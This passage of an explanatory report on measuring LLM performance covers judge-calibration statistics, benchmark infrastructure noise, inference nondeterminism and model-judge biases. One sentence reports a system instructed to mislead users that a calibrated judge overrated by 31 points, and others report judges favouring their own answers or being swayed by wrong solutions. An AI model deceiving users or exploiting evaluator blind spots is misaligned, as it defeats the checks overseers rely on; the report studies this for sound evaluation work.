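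1. The judge grades a large number N of outputs, and the team takes the average.
2. People grade a small random sample of n further outputs, and the judge grades the same ones.
3. On this sample, the team subtracts the judge's grade from the human grade for each output and averages the differences.
4. The team adds that average difference to the judge's average from the first step.

For example, the judge passes 60% of 10,000 summaries. In a sample of 200, people pass 100 and the judge passes 120, so the average difference is −10 points and the estimate is 50%. The variance is

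Var(judge's grade)/N + Var(human grade − judge's grade)/n

The first part is tiny when N is large. The second is small if the two grades usually match, because most of the differences are then zero.

With a poor judge, the differences can vary more than the human labels do, which makes the estimate worse than if the judge were ignored. A refinement avoids this by taking a weighted average of the prediction-powered estimate and the plain average of the human labels. Dorner and colleagues show that with the best weight, the variance is never higher than with human labels alone. The table compares the methods for the same judge, 10,000 judge calls, 200 human labels and a true rate of 50%.

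| Method | Average estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 60% | ±1.0 points |
| Human labels alone | 50% | ±6.9 points |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 50% | ±9.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 50% | ±6.1 points |
| Prediction-powered inference, best weight | 50% | ±5.5 points |

The judge alone has by far the narrowest margin and is the only method that gives the wrong answer.

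### When the calibration set comes from other outputs

Human labels are expensive, so teams like to reuse them. Suppose the 200 labels are for summaries from last year's model, 75% of which were good, while only 50% of the new model's summaries are good. If the judge's mistakes cancelled out on the old summaries, the average difference between its labels and the human ones is zero. Prediction-powered inference then makes no correction and gives an estimate of 60% for the new model. The Rogan-Gladen correction still gives 50%, because q1 and q0 have not changed.

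In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) tested this on 9,999 pairs of answers from Chatbot Arena. Their method, which is closely related to prediction-powered inference, learns a curve that converts the judge's numerical score into an expected label, then adds an average correction. About 51% of the test labels were positive. When they built calibration sets with 30% or 70% positive labels, their method was off by 14 points, while the Rogan-Gladen correction was off by less than one. When the proportions matched, their method's typical error was 0.9 points, against 3.2 for Rogan-Gladen.

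A team that can label a random sample of the outputs it is testing should therefore prefer prediction-powered inference. If it has to rely on old labels, Rogan-Gladen is safer, but only if the judge treats good and bad outputs as it did when those labels were collected. A new model that writes longer answers, or answers in the judge's own style, can change q1 and q0, and old labels would then bias both estimates.

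Landesberg and Narayan found examples of such changes. They had five systems answer about 5,000 prompts, with GPT-4.1 nano as the judge and GPT-5's scores in place of human labels. A correction learned on one system worked for three others, including a larger model, but it overrated a system instructed to mislead users by 31 points out of 100. In a separate test on programming tasks, GPT-4o-mini overrated its own programs by 6.5 points after a correction learned on GPT-4o's programs. They recommend labelling 50 to 200 outputs from each new system to check that the average remaining error is zero, which reduces the number of labels saved by using a judge.

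### How many human labels a judge can save

The number of human labels a judge can replace depends on ρ, the correlation between its grades and the human ones. With unlimited judge calls and the best weight on the judge's grades, prediction-powered inference needs 1 − ρ² times as many human labels as human grading alone for the same precision. In the table's example ρ² is 0.375, so an estimate from 200 human labels and the judge can be as precise as one from 320 human labels without it.

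Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, turns this relationship into a planning rule. If a study would need n* human labels without a judge, and the judge grades N outputs in total, people have to label about

n = N(1 − ρ²)/(N/n* − ρ²)

of them. For n* = 200 and ρ² = 0.7, a judge that grades 2,000 outputs reduces the human labels to 65. No number of further judge calls can bring them below 60. With a weak judge, extra calls do almost nothing: at n* = 100 and ρ² = 0.1, doubling the judged outputs from 200 to 400 saves three human labels. The team needs a pilot study to estimate ρ², and if the pilot overestimates it, the main study will have too few labels.

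Dorner and colleagues prove that ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, and so cannot reach 0.7, if the judge's rate of agreement with the true grades is at least 50% but no higher than the tested model's success rate. In that case, no unbiased method can cut the number of human labels needed by more than half, however many outputs the judge grades.

The proof has two parts. The first uses the Cramér-Rao bound, a lower limit on the variance of unbiased estimates, to show that no unbiased method has lower variance than prediction-powered inference with the best weight. This means that only ρ² matters. The second finds the pattern of mistakes that gives the highest ρ².

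Suppose 90 of 100 outputs are good and a judge grades 90 of the 100 correctly. The most useful such judge fails all 10 bad outputs and 10 good ones. Its 80 passes are all correct, but half of its 20 fails are wrong. The human grades therefore have a variance of 0.25 among the fails and zero among the passes, so the judge leaves a variance of 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05 unexplained. The total variance of the human grades is 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, so the team still needs 0.05/0.09, or 56%, of the labels it would need without the judge. In general, when the judge's accuracy equals the tested model's success rate θ, this share is at least 1/(2θ), which approaches one half only as θ approaches 1. For a model that succeeds 70% of the time, such a judge can save at most 29% of the labels.

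These are best cases. If 90% of outputs are good, a judge that passes 90% at random has the right average score and agrees with people 82% of the time, but its correlation with human labels (ρ) is zero, so it saves no labels.

Dorner and colleagues mostly measured savings below the limit. On MMLU, with the leading models of 2024 as judges, the value of each label rose by a factor of less than two in almost every pairing, and often much less. The exception was when the model being judged was the much weaker Llama 2 7B. The factor stayed below two even when GPT-4 judged the weaker Llama 3 70B. On MT-Bench, which tests how well chatbots follow instructions, GPT-4's verdicts nearly doubled the value of expert labels for some models but never fully doubled it. Using the probability that a judge gives to an answer, instead of a plain right or wrong, helped somewhat. With Llama 3.1 405B as the judge,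 the factor rose slightly above two for Llama 3 70B and stayed below two for the stronger Claude 3.5.

### Ways around the limit

The limit loosens as the judge becomes more accurate than the tested model. A judge that makes half as many mistakes as the model can reduce the number of human labels needed by a factor of up to four, and one that makes a fifth as many can reduce it by a factor of up to ten. Kim's example with ρ² = 0.7 requires a judge that makes at most 60% as many mistakes as the model. This is realistic for a company that uses a small, cheap model in its product and a leading model as the judge, but much less so for a developer whose new model is better than any available judge.

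The judge can also have an easier task than the model. Dorner and colleagues mention tasks where checking is much easier than doing, and tasks with plenty of data for training a specialised grader. A reference answer should help in the same way. For example, it is easy to check whether a summary gives the same contract end date as the answer key, even if that date is hard to find in the 60-page contract.

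The theory also assumes that people label a random sample. In the example with 100 outputs, a team that knew all the judge's passes were correct could have people label only the fails. It would then need only a ninth as many labels as with a random sample. But no team knows this in advance, and checking the passes also takes labels. Dorner and colleagues tried a simpler version by splitting MMLU into its 57 subjects. When GPT-4 judged two stronger models, the factor stayed below two in every subject.

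The theorem applies only to unbiased estimates. A team that can tolerate some bias, such as one that only needs to spot a large drop in quality, may need fewer labels.

### Dividing the budget

Judge calls are cheap but not free, so a team with a fixed budget has to choose between grading more outputs with the judge and buying more human labels. Landesberg and Narayan split the variance of the final score into a part that shrinks with the number of judged outputs, n, and a part that shrinks with the number of labels, m:

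variance ≈ V_judge/n + V_label/m

If a judge call costs c_judge and a label costs c_label, the most precise design for the money has

m/n = √((c_judge/c_label) × (V_label/V_judge))

At this point, the labels' share of the variance equals their share of the spending. If labels in an existing design account for a larger share of the variance than of the spending, the team should buy more of them.

In Landesberg and Narayan's main example, the judge scored 1,000 outputs, and 50 of them (5%) had labels. A label cost about 16 times as much as a judge call. Labels took 44% of the budget, but uncertainty about the correction made up about 90% of the variance. According to the formula, the best share of outputs to label is about 17%. For the same total cost, the judge could score about 490 outputs with 83 of them labeled, which would narrow the interval by about 13%.

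Landesberg and Narayan kept labelling at 5% because, with 5,000 prompts, that was enough to rank 99% of pairs of systems correctly at a fourteenth of the cost of labelling everything. But the judge's raw scores ranked 91% of pairs correctly on average across their experiments, while the usual 95% intervals around those scores never contained the true value. Labels therefore mattered much more for estimating the systems' true scores than for ranking them.

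The 17% also depends on their prices, which were for labels from GPT-5. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) puts a human judgement at $5 and a judge call at one cent or less. At that ratio, with everything else unchanged, the best share is about 3%. If one calibration set serves several systems, the best share rises with the square root of their number, because the team pays for the labels once but for judge calls on each system.

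Teams can also collect more human labels where the judge is less reliable. Kim considers 1,000 outputs in two equal groups, with ρ² at 0.8 in the first and 0.3 in the second. To match 200 human labels, the most efficient design takes 33 labels from the first group and 61 from the second. That is 94 in total, compared with about 101 when both groups are labelled at the same rate. In Kim's examples, the saving was at most 13%, when the judge was excellent on one group and nearly useless on the other, and barely 2% when the difference was moderate.

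Saha and colleagues apply a similar idea to judge calls. A judge may give one output nearly the same mark every time and another output very different marks. Their algorithm first has the judge grade every output a few times to estimate how much each output's marks vary. It then gives each new call to the output with the highest ratio of estimated variance to calls so far, with an allowance for uncertainty in the estimate. On two datasets of rated answers and summaries, the algorithm needed about half as many calls as the closest practical alternatives to bring the largest error on any single output down to the same level.

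That is useful when each mark matters, for example when a developer selects individual answers for training. It helps less with an overall score, where noise in the judge's marks is often a small part of the error. The method also assumes that the judge's average mark for an output is correct, so extra calls bring the estimate closer to that average even when people would disagree with it. Spreading the calls over several judges removes only the mistakes that the judges don't share.

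## Experiments that hold the model fixed and change the test setup

A margin of error calculated from items and runs assumes that the rest of the pipeline stays the same. But two teams testing the same model may use different hardware, prompts and software for reading the answers. Several experiments show how much these differences can change a score.

### Memory limits on an agent test

Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) describes an experiment on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a benchmark in which a model writes programs, installs software and runs tests over many steps. Each task runs in a container, a sealed-off part of a computer with its own share of processor time and memory. The benchmark's makers recommend how much processor time and memory to give each task.

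Anthropic's scores did not match the official leaderboard, and up to 6% of its tasks failed because of infrastructure errors, most of them unrelated to the model's ability. Software that runs containers reserves a guaranteed allocation for each container in advance and shuts the container down if it reaches a kill limit. The problem was that Anthropic had set both to the recommended amount of resources. If a task had 4 gigabytes of memory and briefly needed 4.1, the system killed it, even if the model was about to succeed. The official leaderboard's provider lets containers temporarily exceed their allocation.

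Anthropic then ran the benchmark under six resource settings, with the same Claude model, scaffold and tasks.

| Resources | Infrastructure errors | Success rate compared with strict limits |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to three times that amount | 2.1% | just under 2 points higher (p = 0.40) |
| No limit | 0.5% | 6 points higher (p < 0.01) |

Raising the resource limit to three times the recommended level reduced errors by 3.7 points, but the change in the success rate was within the noise because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Removing the limit reduced errors by another 1.6 points and raised the success rate by almost 4. Fewer crashes can explain less than half of that gain. The rest came from approaches that only work with plenty of memory.

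One task, for example, asks the model to fit a Bayesian network, a statistical model of how variables depend on one another. Some models start by installing the standard Python packages for data analysis. Under tight resource limits, the container runs out of memory during the installation, before the model has written any of the solution. Other models write the mathematics from scratch, which needs much less memory. Tight limits therefore favour lean programs over agents that make good use of heavy tools, and generous limits do the reverse. Both abilities are reasonable to test, but readers can't tell which one a score reflects unless the evaluators report the resource settings.

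The effect was smaller on SWE-bench, whose software repairs need less memory. Over ten runs of each of 227 problems, the score was 1.54 points higher with five times the baseline memory. Other Claude models showed the same trend on Terminal-Bench, though the size of the effect varied. Anthropic has not rigorously tested other companies' models.

Anthropic recommends that benchmarks specify both settings for each task. The kill limit should be high enough to absorb brief spikes, but low enough that scores at the two settings differ by no more than noise. For Terminal-Bench 2.0, a limit of three times the recommended amount meets this standard. The standard is rather weak, because a gap of just under 2 points may be real even if the test is too small to confirm it, and any limit passes more easily on a smaller test. Anthropic also advises scepticism about leaderboard gaps of less than 3 points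 unless the setups are documented and match. Its engineers noticed that pass rates also changed with the time of day, probably because busy servers respond more slowly, but they did not measure this.

### The same agent, run ten times

Agent scores also vary when nobody changes the setup. In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026) tested three open models with two scaffolds and two temperature settings. They ran each of the twelve combinations ten times on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, for 60,000 runs in total. The highest of the ten scores was between 2.2 and 6.0 points above the lowest, depending on the combination. Most papers report a score from one run per task, so a claimed improvement of 2 or 3 points may only be due to a lucky run.

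DeepSWE-preview, a model trained for coding, solved 34.4% of tasks on average with one of the scaffolds, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. By the variance formula given earlier, variation between runs accounted for roughly half the variance of a single-run score, compared with about a quarter in Zhou and colleagues' tests on shorter programming problems. Averaged over the tasks, the model had a 52.9% chance of solving a task at least once in five attempts and a 15.5% chance of solving it all five times.

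An average score can stay steady across runs while results on individual tasks change. *SWE-agent* (2024), an early paper on coding agents, reported fairly low variation after six runs with GPT-4 gave scores between 17.3% and 18.7%. But the agent solved 32.7% of the tasks at least once in those six runs. Scores on a single long task can also vary widely. In *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of agents on business software, one agent's score on one task ranged from 0 to 0.679 out of 1, although the software started in the same state each time.

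Bjarnason and colleagues calculate that, at the median standard deviation of 1.5 points, detecting a true 2-point gap between two agents takes about nine runs of the whole benchmark per agent, and a 1-point gap takes 36. Their agents used about 426,000 tokens per task attempt on average, so the nine-run comparison would need 9,000 attempts and nearly 4 billion tokens. It would only show which agent is better on these 500 tasks, because the calculation leaves out the error from the choice of tasks.

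Small differences early in a run explain much of the variation. In one example, Qwen3-32B had to change how a part of the web framework Django loops over pages. Two runs, both at a temperature of zero, were identical for 93 tokens. Then the model planned to search for the relevant class in one run and to check the source code in the other. In the first run, it searched a single file and later inserted the new code in the wrong place, which broke the program. In the second, it searched the whole directory, studied the code more closely and solved the task.

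### Why temperature zero does not fix the output

In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiment, the standard deviation between runs was never lower at temperature zero than at the temperature the model's developers recommend, and in four of six cases it was higher. Many evaluators expect the same prompt to produce the same text every time at temperature zero, because the model always picks its highest-scoring token. With one scaffold, temperature zero also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average score from 31.4% to 20.4%.

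Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round results to fit, so the order of addition can change a sum. Suppose a computer keeps three significant digits and has to add 1,230, 4 and 4. If it adds them from left to right, it gets 1,234, rounds to 1,230, then adds the second 4 and rounds to 1,230 again. If it adds the two fours first, it gets 1,238 and rounds to 1,240.

This alone wouldn't make outputs vary, because a chip that repeats the same calculation normally gets the same result. Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) traces most of the variation to batching. Servers process requests from several users together to save time, and the software divides its sums differently depending on how many requests are in the batch. A user's result can therefore depend on how many other people are using the server.

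The differences are tiny, but they can change which of two tokens with nearly the same score comes first, and all later text then builds on a different token. Thinking Machines Lab asked the model Qwen3-235B to "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 said Feynman was born in "Queens, New York" and eight said "New York City".

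Hardware and batch size can also change scores. In *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025) ran four models at temperature zero on every combination of two chip types, two chip counts and three batch sizes. They used BF16, a common 16-bit number format that keeps between two and three significant digits. On AIME'24, a set of 30 competition mathematics problems, one reasoning model's accuracy had a standard deviation of 9.15 points across the 12 setups, about the same as the share of heads in 30 coin tosses. On MATH500, which has 500 problems, the same model's standard deviation was about 1 point. Models that write out long chains of reasoning varied more on AIME than models that answer briefly, probably because a longer text has more points where two possible next tokens are nearly tied and runs can diverge.

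With 32-bit numbers, the variation disappeared on AIME and fell to between zero and 0.23 points on MATH500. These numbers take twice as much memory, so Yuan and colleagues suggest storing the model in 16 bits and calculating in 32. The number format can change a model's answers even on a single machine. In *Greedy Decoding Is Not Precision-Invariant* (2026), a small model gave identical answers in two 16-bit formats only 41% of the time, although repeated runs in the same format always gave the same answers.

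### What identical outputs cost

Batch-invariant inference removes the main cause of this variation by splitting each sum the same way regardless of batch size. With this change, all 1,000 of Thinking Machines Lab's answers about Feynman were identical. Inference is slower, however, because the software can no longer choose the fastest method for each batch. In a separate test with a smaller model, generating 1,000 short answers took 55 seconds instead of 26, or 42 after some improvements.

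Later measurements of the slowdown vary widely. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) reports an average slowdown of 34% for the deterministic mode of SGLang, a widely used program for running language models. On larger models, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) found in *CoRun* that batch-invariant calculation cut the number of tokens a server could produce by up to 74%. *LLM-42* (2026) shows that when just one of eleven requests requires repeatable output, the server's total output can fall by 56%, because all eleven then have to use the slower method. *EigenAI* (2026) reports a slowdown of only 1.8%, but that is a company's figure for its own system.

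Zhao and colleagues avoid part of the slowdown from batch-invariant calculation by padding every batch to the same size with dummy requests while the model generates text. One generation step for 32 requests took 19.4 milliseconds with standard software, 88.4 with batch-invariant calculation and 32.6 with their method.

The deterministic modes also don't work in every case. Qin, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Vosti*, tested the modes in SGLang and vLLM, another widely used program, using two configurations of each. They varied the batch, how the software splits a long prompt, and its reuse of stored calculations from earlier requests. On Llama 3.1 8B, three of the four configurations gave identical token scores in every comparison. On Gemma 3 4B, none did, and even when only the batch changed, the scores matched in just 193 to 256 of 296 comparisons. Mismatched scores can change the text,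 but don't always. Qin and colleagues' own system matched in all 5,488 comparisons across seven models, and they proved that it always will for a fixed model and setup on one chip. Neither this guarantee nor Zhao and colleagues' covers different hardware.

SGLang's deterministic mode also works above temperature zero, because the user can fix the seed, the number that determines the random choices. An evaluator can then repeat a test exactly at the temperature customers will use. This is very useful for finding faults, but it doesn't make the score more precise. A fixed seed repeats the same random draw, which may be a lucky one, so the evaluator has to run the test with different seeds to see how far that score is from the typical one.

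### Changes behind an API

Most outside evaluators can't choose these settings, because they reach the model through an API, an interface for sending requests to a provider's servers. Providers often offer a named version that is supposed to stay the same. But *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) points out that providers may still change the software or hardware, adjust the model to block misuse, or substitute a compressed copy that costs less to run.

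In *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026) developed a way to detect such changes using few tokens. They look for very short prompts for which a model's first token varies even at temperature zero. Two tokens are nearly tied on these prompts, so even a small change to the model can make it return the same one every time. They used up to five such prompts on each of 53 commercial services for 23 days and found lasting changes in eight. The provider of one of these eight services confirmed in its public log that it had redirected the name of a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters.

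Most of the sampled services were cheap, so the share of eight in 53 may not hold for others. The method also doesn't show whether a change affects benchmark scores. But checking a service every hour for a year would cost about 50 cents on average, so an evaluator can easily check before and after a long test.

Nominally the same model can score differently depending on which provider runs it. Epoch AI, a research organisation that runs benchmarks independently, tested several open models on the science questions of GPQA-Diamond and found that scores differed between providers for every model. Some providers cut answers off early, rejected requests that came too fast, or set a lower limit on answer length than they advertised. One ignored the setting for how long the model should reason, so the low, medium and high settings all gave the same result. Epoch AI counted failed requests as wrong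 answers in this test, which it normally avoids in its published scores, so the gaps partly reflect how reliable the services were.

Leaving out items that fail to run also makes a score uncertain. Epoch AI notes that OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure difficulties. If a model solves 334 of 477 problems, its score is 70%, but its score on all 500 could be from 66.8% to 71.4%.

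### Prompts, answer extraction and different versions of one test

Two benchmarks with the same name may also differ in their code. Epoch AI compared four public programs that run GPQA-Diamond and found that each used a different prompt and that their default temperatures ranged from 0 to 1. When it tried different prompts and temperatures on one recent reasoning model, its average scores ranged from 74% to 80%. With only 198 questions, these differences were not statistically significant, and repeated runs of a single version varied about as much.

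Older studies found much larger effects of prompt wording. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that many of these effects came from the grading. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 versions of each prompt. On ARC-Challenge, a multiple-choice science test, the usual automatic method compares the probabilities a model gives to the answer options. With this method, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across prompts, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation was 0.5 points when Gemma 2 wrote out its answer and a model judge compared it with the correct one. Switching to the model judge also raised the average correlation between the rankings of four open models under different prompts from 0.30 to 0.92.

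A model judge isn't always necessary. On the mathematics test MATH, a program that recognises equivalent formulas gave rankings as stable as the judge's. The ARC-Challenge comparison also changed two things at once, since the model had to write an answer in one case and only rate the options in the other.

Wording still affected individual answers. Hua and colleagues had people check 50 questions from each benchmark under all 12 prompts. The model was right under some prompts and wrong under others for 27% of the questions overall, and for 48% of those from GPQA-Diamond. Averages can stay stable because some answers improve while others get worse, so a fixed prompt matters more when a team studies particular failures than when it only needs the overall score.

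In *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects by testing ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. Where they could, they reused the models' answers and changed only the step that reads or scores them, which isolates that step's effect exactly. They had to collect new answers to test changes to prompts and generation settings.

Their most dramatic case is RedSage-Bench, a benchmark whose code stops the model at the first line break. Qwen3.6 writes a line break in its reasoning before the answer, so the program had no answer to grade. Letting the model finish, and removing the reasoning before reading the answer, raised its score by 85.9 points.

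Most effects were far smaller. Among the models affected, switching to a different program for extracting answers changed the score by a median of 1.3 points and a maximum of 79.7. Switching between comparing probabilities and reading a written answer changed it by a median of 2.8 points and a maximum of 40.9, and changing the prompting method changed it by a median of 7 and a maximum of 40. A typical choice therefore changes the score by about as much as ordinary noise, or somewhat more, but a few combinations of model and code fail completely.

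When Berriche and colleagues ran all eight benchmarks with one standard set of choices, nine of the ten models moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark. Each model had eight chances to move that far, so the threshold is fairly easy to meet, and their standard set is only one of several defensible ones.

Examples in the prompt can have a similar effect, because they show the model what format to use. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares its own scores for three older models with those from HELM, a public collection of benchmarks that puts worked examples in its prompts. In HELM, the large version of Llama 2 scored 26.1% on MATH and the small version scored 10.7%. In the paper's own runs, which left out the examples and used a temperature of 1 instead of 0, both scored 10.0%.

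### One published setup or an average over several

Evaluators can either fix one setup and publish it in full, or run several and average the scores. A fixed setup suits a team that tests each change to its own product, because the team can compare versions item by item and attribute a drop in the score to the product or to chance. But the score describes the model only under that prompt, memory limit and way of reading answers. A fixed setup also repeats its mistakes. For example, RedSage-Bench's rule about line breaks would give Qwen3.6 the same misleading score every time.

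Averaging scores over several reasonable setups gives a better estimate of how the model does across them, and it doesn't have to take more runs. Suppose scores have a standard deviation of 3 points between setups and 1.5 points between runs of the same setup. A single run then estimates the average across setups with a standard error of 3.4 points. Ten runs of one setup reduce the error only to 3.0, while ten runs split evenly across five setups reduce it to 1.4. Most of the extra work is in building and checking the other four setups.

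That checking has to come first because an average can hide a fault. If an extraction error lowers the score on one of 12 prompts by 80 points, the average falls by almost 7 points, and the model just seems slightly weaker. Most such faults take little effort to find. The team can score its stored answers with a second extraction program, count the empty and unreadable ones, and record infrastructure errors separately from wrong answers.

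To handle numerical noise, Yuan and colleagues recommend several runs at a temperature above zero, reported with error bars. If the team can do only one run, at temperature zero, they recommend 32-bit calculation. Averaging makes sense here because it doesn't matter which chip or batch size produced an answer. It also makes sense for prompt wordings that customers might use interchangeably.

Averaging makes less sense for choices that change the task. The average of Terminal-Bench scores with strict limits and with no limits would describe neither test, so it is better to report both scores. Scaffolds belong in this group too. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) gives scores of 45.9% and 55.4% for Claude Opus 4.5 on the same coding benchmark with two different scaffolds. A company that has already chosen its scaffold and memory limit needs only the score for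 that combination.

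## Experiments that compare model judges with human raters

A model judge saves labour only if its verdicts are close to those of careful people. An early test in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) suggested that GPT-4's were. Six chatbots answered 80 two-part questions on subjects from creative writing to mathematics. GPT-4 and 58 people, mostly graduate students, compared the answers in pairs and either chose the better one or declared a tie. GPT-4 agreed with the human raters on 85% of comparisons, and the raters agreed with each other on 81%.

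Those percentages leave out ties, including comparisons where GPT-4 changed its verdict when the two answers swapped places. With ties counted, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time, and people agreed with each other 63% of the time. Raters who guessed at random would agree half the time without ties and a third of the time with them. After a rough correction for chance, GPT-4's agreement with people is about 0.70 without ties and 0.49 with them. GPT-4 predicted a person's choice as well as another person did, but people often disagreed with each other.

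Agreement also rose with the gap in quality between the two chatbots, from about 70% for similar pairs to close to 100% when one chatbot won almost every time. The six chatbots ranged from GPT-4 to LLaMA-13B, which had no training in following instructions, so many of the comparisons were easy.

When a rater disagreed with GPT-4, the researchers showed the rater GPT-4's explanation. Raters called it reasonable in 75% of these cases and were willing to change their own choice in 34%. The explanations may have contained details the raters had missed, or their fluency may have persuaded the raters. The experiment can't distinguish between these possibilities, which is a good reason to collect human labels before raters see the model's judgment.

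### Order, length and authorship

Zheng and colleagues also tested for position bias, where a judge's verdict depends on the order of the answers. They ran GPT-3.5 twice on each question to get two very similar answers, then showed each judge the pair in both orders. GPT-4 gave the same verdict both times in 65% of cases, GPT-3.5 in 46% and Claude v1 in 24%. Most of the inconsistent verdicts favoured whichever answer came first. Swapping the names "Assistant A" and "Assistant B" raised Claude v1's consistency to 56%, which suggests that the names affected its verdicts too. This was a hard test, because even people could not always tell the answers apart.

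Evaluators can handle position bias in two ways. They can ask the judge twice, once with the answers in each order, and count a win only if both verdicts agree. This doubles the cost and records a tie whenever the verdicts disagree. They can instead choose the order at random, which adds no cost and cancels the bias on average over many comparisons, though individual verdicts may still be wrong. Adding three worked examples to the prompt raised GPT-4's consistency from 65% to 77.5% but made each call four times as expensive. The researchers left the examples out of their main experiments, partly because a more consistent judge isn't necessarily more accurate.

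One test of length bias used 23 answers that contained a list, with a reworded copy of the list inserted above the original. The copy made the answers longer but added no information. GPT-3.5 and Claude v1 each preferred the longer version in 21 of the 23 cases, and GPT-4 preferred it in two.

Evidence that judges favour their own answers was weaker. GPT-4 gave itself a win rate 10% higher than human raters did, and Claude v1 gave itself one 25% higher. But GPT-3.5 did not favour itself, and the judges also favoured some other models. A controlled test would require rewriting an answer in another model's style without changing its quality, which is difficult.

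The judges were also poor at grading mathematics. On ten questions, each judged with the answers in both orders, GPT-4 accepted a wrong answer in 14 of 20 cases, including on elementary problems that it could solve when asked separately. The wrong answers it was shown seem to have misled it. Failures fell to 6 of 20 when the prompt told GPT-4 to solve the problem before grading, and to 3 when it solved the problem in a separate call and then received its own solution as a reference.

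All three judges are now obsolete, and their error rates are a poor guide to those of current models. The tests are still useful because a team can swap, pad and corrupt a few dozen answers in an afternoon and see how a new judge's verdicts change.

### Ten current judges, with different prompts and scales

Judges have improved a great deal since then. In *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026) tested ten recent models on two kinds of task. In the first, the models rated 501 sentences for sentiment and 521 for toxicity. Ten people had rated each sentiment sentence from 1 to 7, and fifteen had rated each toxicity sentence. The study combined each model with three prompts, from a bare instruction to a long guide with examples, and four scales (1 to 7, −3 to 3, 0 to 1 and 0 to 100), which gave 120 judge designs for sentiment and 120 for toxicity.

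After conversion to the 1–7 scale, the typical judge's average mark differed from the human average by 0.11 points. This difference understates the judges' errors, because marks that are too high cancel out marks that are too low. On individual sentences, the typical error was 0.37 points for sentiment and 0.61 for toxicity. TextBlob, an older program that scores sentiment with word lists and rules, had an average within 0.02 points of the human one, closer than the typical judge's, but its typical error on individual sentences was 1.46 points.

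The choice of scale mattered most for toxicity. On the scale from −3 to 3, judges rated sentences 0.31 points too toxic on average, probably because 0 looks like the natural mark for a neutral sentence even though the harmless end of the scale is −3. In the worst case, changing only the scale moved a judge's average by 0.93 points. Long prompts that explained each mark reduced the problem. Switching between the other scales moved the toxicity average by only 0.07 points.

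In the second task, the judges had to decide whether Gemini 3.1 Pro had correctly answered each of 600 difficult questions from Humanity's Last Exam. They were given the question, the model's answer and the correct answer. Accuracy averaged 96.5% across 60 designs (ten models, three prompts and two levels of reasoning effort). Lower reasoning effort, which makes a model write less reasoning before its verdict, changed accuracy by 0.1 percentage points, so teams with a similar task can probably use it to save money.

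The 96.5% average accuracy should be interpreted cautiously, because most of the answer key came from the judges' own verdicts. When at least 90% of the 60 judge designs gave the same verdict on an item, Vaugrante and Hagendorff took that verdict as correct. This settled 553 of the 600 items, and people resolved the other 47. A mistake shared by nearly all the judges would therefore count as correct. Average accuracy would have exceeded 90% even if every judge had been wrong on all 47 disputed items. On those items, it was 64.4%. Because the judges disagreed most on these items, the true accuracy on all 600 is probably much closer to 96.5%, but this experiment can't show how close.

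### Equally accurate judges, different scores

Accuracy also doesn't show which kind of mistake a judge tends to make. Vaugrante and Hagendorff define leniency as the share of a judge's errors in which it passes a wrong answer. Leniency was 97.2% for Gemini 3.7 Flash and 41.1% for GPT-5.6 Terra, a gap of 56.1 points, although their accuracies differed by only 1.5 points. To show the practical effect, the last column of the table gives the difference between the numbers of the two kinds of error, divided by the 3,600 verdicts each model gave.

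| Judge | Accuracy | Wrong answers passed | Right answers failed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 94.1% | 208 | 6 | 5.6 points too high |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 95.6% | 65 | 93 | 0.8 points too low |
| gpt-oss 120b | 97.9% | 32 | 42 | 0.3 points too low |

If a company replaced GPT-5.6 Terra with Gemini 3.7 Flash as its judge, its product's score would rise by more than six points even if the product stayed the same. Correcting for judge error could remove this increase, but only if the company estimates the error rates again for the new judge. Gemini 3.7 Flash may have been lenient because the answers came from another Google model. The experiment used answers from only one model, so it can't distinguish leniency towards Google models from leniency towards all models.

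The prompt had a smaller effect in the same direction for nine of the ten models. Leniency fell from 81.3% with the shortest prompt to 52.4% with the longest, while accuracy hardly changed. The drop may reflect a stricter standard rather than the extra detail, because the long prompt told judges to check the reasoning as well as the final answer, and to fail any response with a critical error even if its conclusion looked right. A team should decide which standard it wants before it compares prompts.

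### Close contests between strong models

Results look much worse when judges have to predict which of two good answers a person will prefer. In *JudgeArena*, Lushtaku, Kargi and colleagues (2026) tested judges on 2,000 English comparisons from LMArena (formerly Chatbot Arena), involving the 20 models with the most votes. The table shows some of their results. Rank correlation measures how closely the judge's ranking of the 20 models matches the voters' ranking, where 1 is a perfect match.

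| Judge | Kappa with voters | Rank correlation (95% interval) | Cost of 1,000 verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (open) | 0.17 | 0.72 (0.36 to 0.91) | $0.25 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash (closed) | 0.17 | 0.73 (0.37 to 0.91) | $0.47 |
| Qwen3.5 122B (open) | 0.15 | 0.69 (0.29 to 0.92) | $4.16 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 (open) | 0.13 | 0.78 (0.47 to 0.92) | $0.44 |
| GPT-5.4 nano (closed) | 0.11 | 0.75 (0.39 to 0.91) | $0.36 |
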